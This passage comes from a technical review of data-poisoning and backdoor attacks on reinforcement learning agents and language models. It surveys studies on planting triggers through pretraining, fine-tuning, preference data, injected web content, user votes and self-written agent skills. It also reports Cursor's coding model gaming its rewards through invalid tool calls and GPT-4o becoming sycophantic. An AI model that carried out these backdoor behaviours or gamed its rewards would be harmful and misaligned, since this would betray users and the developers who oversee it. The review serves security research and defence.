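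Yu and colleagues tested no defence, so the claim that this check would work is an inference. An attacker who expected the check could try to inflate only the values of actions that the policy doesn't yet take. The operators would then also have to try some of those actions, or fine-tune a copy of the agent under supervision. A short trial could end too early, since the return on Hopper didn't reach its low point until around iteration 46,000 of live training.

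Operators could also inspect the rewards. The attack on the robots changes rewards by an average of at most 0.08 across the whole log, which would hardly affect summary statistics. Individual changes are much easier to see, because genuine Hopper rewards lie between 0 and 6 and the attack can change a single reward by 5.

A test in which the agent always takes its most likely action can miss another kind of damage. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, corrupted 30% of a log and then half of the live trajectories as the system stored them. The corrupted data left the policy with small probabilities of taking many poor actions, and an agent that explores by sampling from its policy will take some of them.

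He and colleagues compared IQL with RIQL, a version built to withstand corrupted logs, on three robots and four types of corruption. After offline training, RIQL averaged 58.4 and IQL 44.5. After fine-tuning, RIQL fell to 54.9 while IQL rose to 50.3. RIQL's worst drop was on Hopper with corrupted observations, from 78.3 to 29.2. These results show that robustness in the offline stage may not last through fine-tuning. However, the tests used random noise, and the corruption continued during live training, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the log.

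How the agents explored made a large difference. When He and colleagues kept the pre-trained policy alongside a new one and steered exploration away from unlikely, low-value actions, RIQL's average after fine-tuning rose to 75.2. Zhou and colleagues speed up clean fine-tuning by training several times on each live record, but this slightly reduced overall performance when the data were corrupted.

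### When a whole team starts learning live

The handover is harder for a team because each agent's pre-trained values depend on its teammates behaving in familiar ways. If ten agents each act at random 10% of the time, all ten follow their pre-trained policies in only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of steps. In the other 65%, the shared reward reflects at least one random action, and most agents can't tell who took it. The policies then start to change, so values that were accurate at the handover soon go out of date.

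Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Offline-to-Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning...*, address both the unlearning and the exploration. Their method, OVMSE, keeps a copy of the pre-trained Q-values for joint actions. During live training, it compares the remembered value with the usual live target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and takes the larger:

$$\bar Q_{\text{OVM}} = \max\Big(\bar Q_{\text{offline}}(\tau,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(\tau',a')\Big).$$

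Here $\tau$ is what the agents have observed and done so far, and $\tau'$ is the same history one step later. The team trains towards a weighted average of this target and the live one. The weight on the memory target, $\lambda$, starts at 1 and declines over time. If the remembered value is 8 and the live target is 3, the team trains towards 8 at first, 5.5 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and 3.5 when it is 0.1. An early run of low estimates therefore can't erase what the team learned offline.

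The second part of OVMSE is sequential exploration, in which only one agent at a time acts at random. For ten agents with ten actions each, this limits exploration around the current joint action to 90 alternatives, out of ten billion joint actions. If the agents can't communicate, each explores with a tenth of the usual probability, which keeps the average number exploring at once no higher than in the coordinated version. Unilateral coverage also requires one-agent deviations, but from an equilibrium, and the team's current policies may not be one. Sequential exploration rarely finds improvements that need two agents to change together.

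In *Hybrid Offline-Online Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Wireless Resource Management* (2026), by contrast, when one agent explores, it signals its neighbours to explore too, because its reward depends on the actions of the whole neighbourhood.

Zhong and colleagues tested OVMSE in simulated StarCraft battles. The table gives median win rates after fine-tuning. "Caution dropped" means ordinary fine-tuning after a conservative offline stage, and "caution kept" means the CQL penalty continues during live training. The team in the last column never used the log.

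| Team and log | OVMSE | Caution dropped | Caution kept | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents against 8, replayed training data | 71% | 51% | 13% | 32% |
| 6 against 8, medium play | 60% | 53% | 34% | 32% |
| 5 against 6, replayed training data | 69% | 71% | 20% | 64% |
| 5 against 6, medium play | 70% | 63% | 24% | 64% |
| 8 against 8, replayed training data | 81% | 75% | 4% | 53% |
| 8 against 8, medium play | 87% | 75% | 17% | 53% |

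OVMSE did best in five of the six cases. In five cases, teams that stayed cautious did worse than teams that had never seen the log, so an unsuitable handover can cancel all the benefit of pre-training. OVMSE also lost less performance at the start of live training than the other methods, and in the 6-against-8 battles it reached a 40% win rate about 1.5 million steps earlier. Removing the memory made the initial drop larger in an easier battle, and in the 6-against-8 battle with medium play, the team then needed 2 million steps to catch up. Zhong and colleagues also saw offline knowledge hold some teams back, which is why the memory's weight declines.

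All of these logs were clean. No published study appears to have tested poisoning of a multi-agent system that trains offline and then online. Even for purely offline training, *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attacks single agents and leaves teams to future work. Its attack, which replaces the most influential recorded actions, cut one algorithm's score on Hopper from 106.8 to 23.4. A simple test before fine-tuning would reveal a drop that large.

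OVMSE's memory treats a high value the same way whether it is accurate or inflated. If poison had raised the remembered value of a bad joint action from 3 to 8, the calculation above would be the same, and the memory would keep the value too high while live feedback pushed it down. The agents could then keep choosing the bad joint action for longer than they would without the memory. The memory's declining weight limits this effect, but some of it persists if the final weight is above zero. This is an inference, and an experiment would have to show whether the effect matters in practice, since an attacker must first inflate the values of the right joint actions through a neural network shared by the team.

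### When live data become the next log

An attack on online training can also affect later offline training, because developers often save the records of a live training run and use them to train another agent offline. The log in Zhou and colleagues' peg-insertion experiment and the logs of replayed training data in the StarCraft tests came from such runs. If someone manipulated the live run, the new agent trains on the manipulated records.

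In the two-player example game, the smallest live attack that steers player 2 to action 2 falsifies rewards in at most 600 of 10,000 rounds, because each player strays from the target at most 300 times. But these include every round in which player 2 tried action 1. Whenever player 1 also chose action 1, player 2's reward is recorded in the saved log as 1/3 instead of the true 1. A new player 2 that learns from this log will choose action 2, because its reward of 2/3 is higher than 1/3.

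Editing an evenly spread log of the same size after the fact would take a total change of about 2,167, compared with at most 300 for the live attack. But the log saved from the live attack contains few records of action 1, whose rewards the attacker falsified, so a little honest data can make that action look better again. Slightly more honest records than false ones are enough. This calculation is an illustration and does not appear in any of the papers.

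Direct evidence about this cycle is limited. He, Ye and colleagues corrupt live records in storage, but the same agent collects the records and trains on them. They don't steer a live learner and then pass its records to a new offline learner.

The damage could last through several generations of agents. If the new player 2 explores little once deployed and the developers save its records too, the next log will contain thousands more rounds of action 2 and very few genuine rounds of action 1. Most of the evidence about action 1 would still be the original false records, long after the attacker had left.

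## Poison carried through the training stages of language models

Developers of language models also train in stages, usually several offline ones followed by an online one. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so a behaviour planted early has to survive all the later training before it can do harm. Experiments have given conflicting results on how often such behaviours survive.

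### Which stages use fixed data

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. For an agent, the examples are traces, which are step-by-step recordings of an agent using tools. Both stages are offline because they use data collected beforehand.

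Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The labels usually come from paid annotators or another model, though a deployed product can also collect votes from its users. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, it maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

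where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the previous stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the copy. The model writes no responses of its own, so DPO is offline too.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses the same kind of pairs less directly. The developer first trains a reward model to give preferred responses higher scores. The language model then writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO maximises

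$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the score and the KL term measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy. This stage is online because the current model writes the responses. But the reward model comes from a fixed file of pairs, so an attacker who swaps labels in that file can corrupt the live rewards without touching the live loop.

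In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score often comes from an automatic check of, for example, whether the answer is correct.

### Poison split between two stages

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests poisoning in supervised fine-tuning and preference training, separately and together, on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The poison planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a fixed phrase.

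The fine-tuning data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 paired a harmful request with a refusal. The attacker added the phrase to some of these 4,500 requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 90 of them (2%) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase and almost none that didn't. For preference training, the attacker added the phrase to some prompts in a public set of human judgements about harmlessness and swapped their labels.

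When the preference data were clean, both DPO and PPO reduced the backdoor's success rate to near zero in all four models. The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B when the attacker could also poison the DPO data.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
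| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call these effects additive and argue that splitting 1.5% poison between the stages works better than putting it all in one. However, the two percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't hold the amount of poison constant. Half a percent of the refusal examples, for instance, is only about 22 records. The comparison does show that a few poisoned examples in the earlier stage can reduce how many preference pairs the attacker has to flip later.

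Under PPO, neither attack worked alone. Flipping 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect on a model fine-tuned on clean data. The same flips preserved the backdoor in the larger models if 2% of the refusal examples were also poisoned. The combination failed on Qwen3 1.7B even with 10% of the pairs flipped.

A likely reason is that PPO can reinforce only what the model itself writes, whereas DPO trains directly on the harmful responses in the file. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes 100,000 responses during PPO, 5,000 of them to prompts with the trigger. If it complies once in 10,000 tries, the poisoned reward model will probably have no harmful response to reward. If earlier poisoning has raised its compliance rate to 90%, there will be about 4,500. This explanation is an inference, and the comparison is imperfect because the DPO runs updated every weight in the language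 model, while the PPO runs trained only a small set of added weights.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, but their three-stage runs complicate this conclusion. When a clean DPO stage came between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, the backdoor largely failed to return, although one planted during DPO did survive into PPO. In the two-stage runs, the backdoor went through no clean preference training before the poisoned stage. Those results therefore also fit the simpler explanation that poisoned preference data keep a backdoor from fading but don't revive one that has already faded.

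The strong combined results also depend on both stages using the same trigger, which requires one attacker or two who coordinate. When the stages used different triggers on Llama-3 8B, the later attack had a much larger effect. A clean reward model gave responses an average score of 1.14 with neither trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers together gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone.

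### Backdoors planted in pre-training

An attacker who can only post text on the web has to poison the model during pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an attacker could plant a harmful action in an agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned in the main runs. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, all without poisoned data, to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer.

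The planted action was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that script at any time, so poisoning the corpus once lets them choose later what the agent does.

The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations imitate conversations in which an agent meets the trigger and carries out the action. Declarations are ordinary-looking texts, such as changelogs or forum answers, that present the link between trigger and action as fact. They also compared two kinds of trigger: a rare string that the attacker must place in something the agent reads, and file paths containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. The table gives the results for declarations after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

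| Model size | Trigger | Prompts with a success in 32 tries | Successful single tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean DPO and GRPO barely changed the largest model's result for file paths, which was already 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. On prompts without the trigger, the trained agents almost never took the action. However, results varied a lot between runs, and for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts with a success ranged from 24% to 84%.

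In the rare-string row, the attack succeeds on 1.8% of single tries. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 32 tries would produce at least one success on roughly 40% of prompts. The actual figure is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts, and repeated attempts help the attacker less than the single-try rate suggests.

Demonstrations were much less effective, working on 3.2% of prompts in the largest model with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a response pattern but creates no pressure to correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

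### Why clean training removes some backdoors

Clean DPO erased the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted but not the one that Hu and colleagues planted, although both studies took preference pairs from the same public source. The content of those pairs probably explains the difference. Judgements about harmlessness train a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the behaviour Sanderson and colleagues planted, but they contain little or nothing about running a script when a certain file path appears, as Hu and colleagues' backdoor does. The way the studies measured success can't explain the difference, since half of all single tries still succeeded in Hu and colleagues' largest model.

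The amount of poison also differed. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned at most 180 fine-tuning examples, while 0.1% of Hu and colleagues' corpus is roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also ran DPO at a fifth of the learning rate that Sanderson and colleagues used. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

Other studies used clean training that neither discouraged nor rewarded the backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made a customer-service agent leak user data, then ran GRPO on clean tasks with a reward for completing them. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a programming agent upload credentials, then trained the agent with clean supervised fine-tuning followed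 by GRPO.

| Planted behaviour | Clean training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking user data, 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uploading credentials, 7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 20% |
| Same agent, continued | GRPO | 20% | 20% |
| Uploading credentials, 30 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 7% |
| Same agent, continued | GRPO | 7% | 8% |

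In both studies, the backdoor was about as strong after reinforcement learning as before. A reward for finishing the task doesn't penalize leaking data if the model still finishes the task. The effect of supervised fine-tuning on clean data is less predictable. It removed most of the credential backdoor, but when Boisvert and colleagues continued training heavily poisoned models on clean traces, the attack still succeeded in over 90% of customer-service tasks and in all web-browsing tasks.

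Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it essentially robust to poisoned preference data. Its rewards come from a rule, so an attacker has no outside preference labels to flip, but other attacks are still possible. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in which a small amount of poisoned training data makes harmful responses earn positive rewards and refusals earn penalties.

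GRPO with no poison in it can still strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach models to send questions to an attacker's server, which replied with correct answers. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time, but GRPO reinforced the behaviour because correct answers earn reward. Qwen3-8B never contacted the server on its training questions in the first 144 steps, but did so almost every time by step 300. On unfamiliar questions, the rate reached about 20%.

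Like a poisoned log that inflates a control agent's Q-values, this attack would pass most tests run before live training starts. It also lets an attacker who began with a fixed file influence the online stage, because the attacker's server receives the model's questions and the attacker can choose the replies. In one experiment, the server added a product recommendation to its answers. Mentions of that brand rose from 7% to 68% on new shopping questions, even though the model could answer these without contacting the server. Claude Haiku 4.5, the other model tested, refused to repeat the recommendation but still learned to send its questions to the server.

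The attack works only if the training environment allows outside network connections, the server stays reachable, and the initial habit is strong enough. In a run with less poisoned fine-tuning data, 600 steps of the same training did not amplify the habit. PPO with a poisoned reward model has a similar requirement, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that the model never produces.

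### Poisoning the place where traces are collected

Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers send a strong "teacher" agent to use websites and tools, record what it does and fine-tune a cheaper "student" on the traces. The attacker in Boisvert and colleagues' main experiment can't edit the dataset and controls only part of the environment that the teacher visits, such as a web page or a tool:

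1. The attacker hides instructions in the page or in the tool's output.
2. The teacher reads them and sends private information to the attacker's server while doing its task.
3. The developer's software records the whole episode as a useful trace.
4. The student trains on the trace and learns to do the same when the hidden text appears.

For web browsing, the traces also had to pass two automatic filters. Language models labelled each trace with a goal and judged its quality, and enough poisoned traces passed both filters for the attack to work. The students were sometimes vulnerable to the hidden instructions before training, so the last two columns show how much the poisoned training increased that vulnerability.

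| Task | Poisoned traces | Share of training data | Attack success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 200 | 5% | 17% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 1,242 | 2.3% | 41% | 92% |

The trigger is the injected text itself, so the attack makes the student far more likely to follow one particular injection. Planting a backdoor with an innocent-looking trigger would take another step. The student still learned useful skills from the poisoned traces. Its task success in customer service rose from 23% to 44%, so a developer comparing the student before and after training would see an improvement.

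This attack is the language-model version of a participant shaping a log by behaving oddly while someone records it. The student learns entirely offline, but the attacker influences the training data during live interaction. Once the developer has saved the traces, removing the hidden text from the website doesn't repair the dataset.

### How much poison a larger dataset needs

A larger log made reward poisoning more expensive in the two-player example game. Backdoors can avoid this, because clean data don't contradict them.

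Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, most of them on amounts of text that grew with model size. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

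However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. Their backdoor added a hidden data upload to an agent's normal tool calls. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service task, 40 directly poisoned traces had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%.

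In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, clean examples helped the attacker by teaching the model when to behave normally. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 agents with a working backdoor took the harmful action on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 agents were this selective.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user with a particular name, each answered with an outdated bird name. When they then asked the model general questions under that name, 8% of the answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, to the training data raised the share to 72%, while answers to other users stayed mostly modern.

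They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts how old-fashioned an answer should be as $w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{name}}$ when the trigger name is present and $w_{\text{task}}$ when it is absent. If all the data contain the name, training determines only the sum, so $w_{\text{task}}$, the weight for the task of naming birds, can account for the style. Clean examples push $w_{\text{task}}$ towards 0, so $w_{\text{name}}$ has to account for the style instead. The name then triggers the style on other topics too. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore see almost no effect and still get a backdoor after mixing it with clean data.

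None of this shows that 250 documents could backdoor a finished agent. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened their backdoors, and they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic later stages of training. Hu and colleagues tested this and found that 250 documents had no effect in any of five runs on models of up to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent took the harmful action at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual tries.

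The other small-dose runs leave it unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for agents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the same trigger, the attack worked on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on two and a half times as much text. The difference could be due to dilution, but it could equally be noise, because these were single runs and 2,500 documents did slightly better than 50,000 in the larger model.

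### Many agents built on one base model

Developers often start from a model that someone else trained. For example, Zhan and colleagues note that Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Boisvert and colleagues warn that one compromised base model could pass a backdoor to thousands of products, because so few suppliers provide these models.

The experiments measure only one step in that chain, from a single poisoned model to a single developer's agent. The backdoor's survival rate in that step ranged from 7% to 100%. If many developers adapted the same model, the backdoor would probably be strong in some products and nearly gone in others, depending on whether each developer's training happened to work against it, have no effect on it or reward it. A clean test result for one developer's product would then be weak evidence that another's was clean.

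A backdoor in a model weakens checks that rely on several agents built on that model. Suppose an operator has three agents check each file, and a harmful command in the file runs only if all three approve the file. If each agent wrongly approves 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three do so once in a million cases. If they share a backdoor that works on 20% of tries, again independently, and all read a file containing the trigger, all three approve it in 0.8% of cases, or 8,000 times as often. If the backdoor always works, the second and third agents add no protection against it.

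These figures are illustrative, and none of these studies tested several agents with a shared backdoor in one environment. In the StarCraft experiments, one compromised unit caused a team of eight to lose because its teammates relied on it. A backdoor in a shared base model could make every member of a team misbehave at once, without the attacker controlling any of them beforehand.

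## Language-model agents that keep learning after deployment

A language-model agent can keep learning after its developer releases it, so an attacker who missed the earlier training stages gets another chance to interfere. A self-evolving agent is an online learner because it rewrites its own memory, skills or weights from experience gathered in use. Anyone who gives it a task, votes on its answers or writes a page that it reads can influence what it learns.

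### Weights, memories and skills

Developers can update a model's weights using feedback from its users, such as votes on its responses. An agent can also store memories, which are notes that it retrieves in later sessions. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Finally, an agent can turn what it learned from past tasks into skills, which are reusable instructions or code that it loads for similar tasks.

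| | Weights | Memories | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can influence them** | Users whose votes or behaviour the developer trains on | Users, and anyone who writes something the agent reads | Anyone who can submit tasks or add skills |
| **When a change takes effect** | At the next model release | Often in the next session | After the agent next reviews its completed tasks |
| **Whom it reaches** | Everyone who uses the model | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Everyone whose agent uses the same skills |
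| **How to undo it** | Restore an earlier version or retrain without the bad data | Delete the entry and any rules based on it | Delete or rewrite the skill and any copies |

Restoring earlier weights also discards everything useful the model has learned since. If the false votes stay in the training data, the next update can bring the problem back. Memories and skills are usually readable text, so an operator can remove one entry and keep the rest, but the operator first has to recognise which entry is harmful.

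One false memory can influence an agent for a long time. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which an attacker can write to memory, and finds that agents designed to store and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 long tasks spread over several sessions. All five were vulnerable, but the effects on the agents' later behaviour varied substantially with the design of the memory.

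### How one user's votes can change a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who is an ordinary user and can write prompts and vote on responses, but can't edit the responses or the training data. An attack seems difficult under these limits because a model rarely makes the false claim that the attacker wants to upvote.

The attacker gets round this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoting the false one and downvoting the true one. A roughly even choice works best, because the attacker can't upvote a response that never appears, and upvoting one the model is already certain to give changes little. The two models tested, each with 7 billion parameters, produced the false statement 47% and 68% of the time.

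Most of the experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from votes on single responses instead of pairs. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with a vote $f$ of 1 or −1, KTO minimises

$$1 - \sigma\left(f\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0(x)\right]\right).$$

The symbols $\pi$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in DPO, and $z_0(x)$ measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy on that prompt. An upvote makes a response more likely and a downvote makes it less likely. The formula has no term for whether the response is true or why the user voted as they did.

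In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from a public set of ordinary feedback. After training, the model chose a false claim about a fictional entity in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. It chose false financial news in 81%, up from 34%. On open-ended programming tasks, it wrote code with the attacker's security flaw 60% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test changed little.

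Ordinary feedback didn't weaken the attack much. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract the attacker's votes. For the same reason, clean data failed to cancel some of the backdoors planted before deployment.

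The results are much weaker when the model has to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them malicious, the model went back to its original answers about fictional entities and financial news. It took 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, to make it give false answers 16% of the time, and a single user of a popular product could hardly supply half of all the feedback.

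The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues describe the effects under DPO as comparable, but they report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. They didn't test commercial systems, which may have additional safeguards. The experiments show that one user's votes can push a model towards something it already knows how to do, such as writing insecure code. They are much weaker evidence that votes can give it a new false belief that it will state unprompted.

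### Collecting votes now and training later

Training on batches of votes lies between online and offline learning. As in online learning, the deployed model writes the responses that users vote on. The developer then trains the model on a fixed batch of those votes without further interaction, as in offline learning. After the updated model is deployed, users vote on its responses.

The attacker can adapt only between updates, by checking after each release whether the previous votes worked and changing their prompts. Monthly updates give them 12 chances a year to do this, while an update every five hours could give them about 1,750. Frequent updates also leave the developer less time to inspect each batch, although the developer can correct a bad update sooner.

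### Deployed models that changed through use

Tay, the chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks, is the best-known early case. Microsoft launched it in March 2016, took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. Some of the offensive messages repeated what users had told Tay to say, so those messages aren't evidence that it had learned anything.

Feedback can also cause harm when nobody is attacking. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI attributed this to the combined effect of several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Such votes can favour agreeable answers even when users vote honestly.

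A more recent case comes much closer to continuous online learning. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor updated its coding model, Composer, from live use as often as every five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the weights.
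3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check for serious regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts collecting again.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data come from the model being trained. In a comparison on live users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

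It also taught the model two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the rewards to correct both problems.

Jackson and colleagues don't discuss malicious users. A group of accounts could try to send false rewards by keeping bad edits and complaining about good ones, but each account would contribute very little to such a large batch. The vote experiments suggest that a small share of the feedback can sometimes be enough, but they used at most about 10,000 examples, so they are weak evidence about a system of this size.

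Other products limit whose feedback counts. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that lets a company's experts rate and comment on records of what the company's agents did, and uses these ratings to improve the agents. Outsiders cannot submit ratings, but they may still be able to influence the tasks and documents that appear in the records.

### BadEvolve and the agent's own skills

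*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents that have two parts, both run by language models. A solver carries out tasks, and an evolver reads the records of the solver's work and writes skills for later use. The attacker can only submit tasks and can't edit the records or the skills.

The BadEvolve attack adds 20 poisoned tasks to the 40 or 50 clean ones from which the agent learns. Each poisoned task includes the same extra instruction to perform a certain action whenever a trigger is present. The solver follows the instruction, so the same pattern appears in many of the records given to the evolver. If the evolver writes the pattern into a skill as a general rule, the skill becomes a backdoor, and the trigger can then cause the action in later tasks that don't include the instruction.

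The attack has to pass four stages:

1. **Induction:** the evolver writes the harmful rule into a skill.
2. **Activation:** the solver loads that skill when it gets a task with the trigger.
3. **Following:** the solver does what the rule says.
4. **Effect:** this produces the result the attacker wants.

If $p_I$ is the chance of passing the first stage, and each later term is the chance of passing a stage after passing all the earlier ones, the overall success rate is

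$$p_I \times p_{A \mid I} \times p_{F \mid A} \times p_{E \mid F}.$$

In one trial, activation and following both had a pass rate of 100%, but induction had a pass rate of 40%, so the attack succeeded 40% of the time. Rewriting the instruction to improve induction raised induction's pass rate to 80% and the attack's success rate to 79.5%.

A simpler attack has a language model rewrite the instruction repeatedly, guided by the overall success rate, the resulting skills and the records of the agent's work, without measuring the individual stages. On agents running GPT-OSS-120B, its success rate averaged 28.8% across eight combinations of agent design and task type, and it failed completely in three of them. The language model often misjudged why an attempt had failed. Improving one stage could also break another. In one case, a rewrite raised the pass rate for induction from 40% to 80% but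 reduced activation to zero, because the solver never loaded the skill that contained the rule.

BadEvolve gives the language model the pass rate for each stage. It keeps a rewrite only if it improves the overall success rate or, when that rate barely changes, the progress through the stages. It also keeps a list of rejected rewrites to avoid repeating them. The attacker does all this on a private copy of the agent before submitting anything to the real one. The attacker can therefore prepare this attack on an online learner in advance, as with an attack on an offline learner's log.

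The main tests used agents running Kimi-K2.5 and four methods for creating skills. The attack's goal was to make the agent add an unwanted action or message while still answering correctly. The table shows success rates averaged across the four methods. The fixed recipe is a hand-designed attack called TBA.

| Tasks | BadEvolve | Simpler rewriting attack | Fixed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 85.5% | 21.8% | 46.5% |
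| Questions about Wikipedia tables | 82.8% | 40.4% | 36.9% |
| Questions about US Treasury bulletins | 70.7% | 21.1% | 29.5% |
| **All tasks** | **79.6%** | **27.8%** | **37.6%** |

Accuracy on tasks without the trigger fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average, so an ordinary performance test would probably miss the backdoor. Each attack success rate is an average of three runs, and many are close to 33%, 67% or 100%. This suggests that the attack tends to work almost every time in some runs and hardly at all in others, depending on what the evolver writes.

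Making the agent give wrong answers was harder, since the evolver is supposed to learn what leads to correct ones. On the questions about Wikipedia tables, with one skill-writing method, the trigger made wrong 80% of Kimi-K2.5's otherwise correct answers and 54% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The evolver had recorded the corruption as a normal step in the solution.

The attacker needs to know how the agent writes its skills and which clean tasks it learns from, but not which language model it uses. When the attacker's private copy of the agent ran a different model from the real agent, the attack still succeeded 84.6% of the time on average in the settings tested. The attacker supplied about a third of all the tasks, which would be difficult in a busy service, and attacks with fewer poisoned tasks generally worked less well. Lin and colleagues tested no defences.

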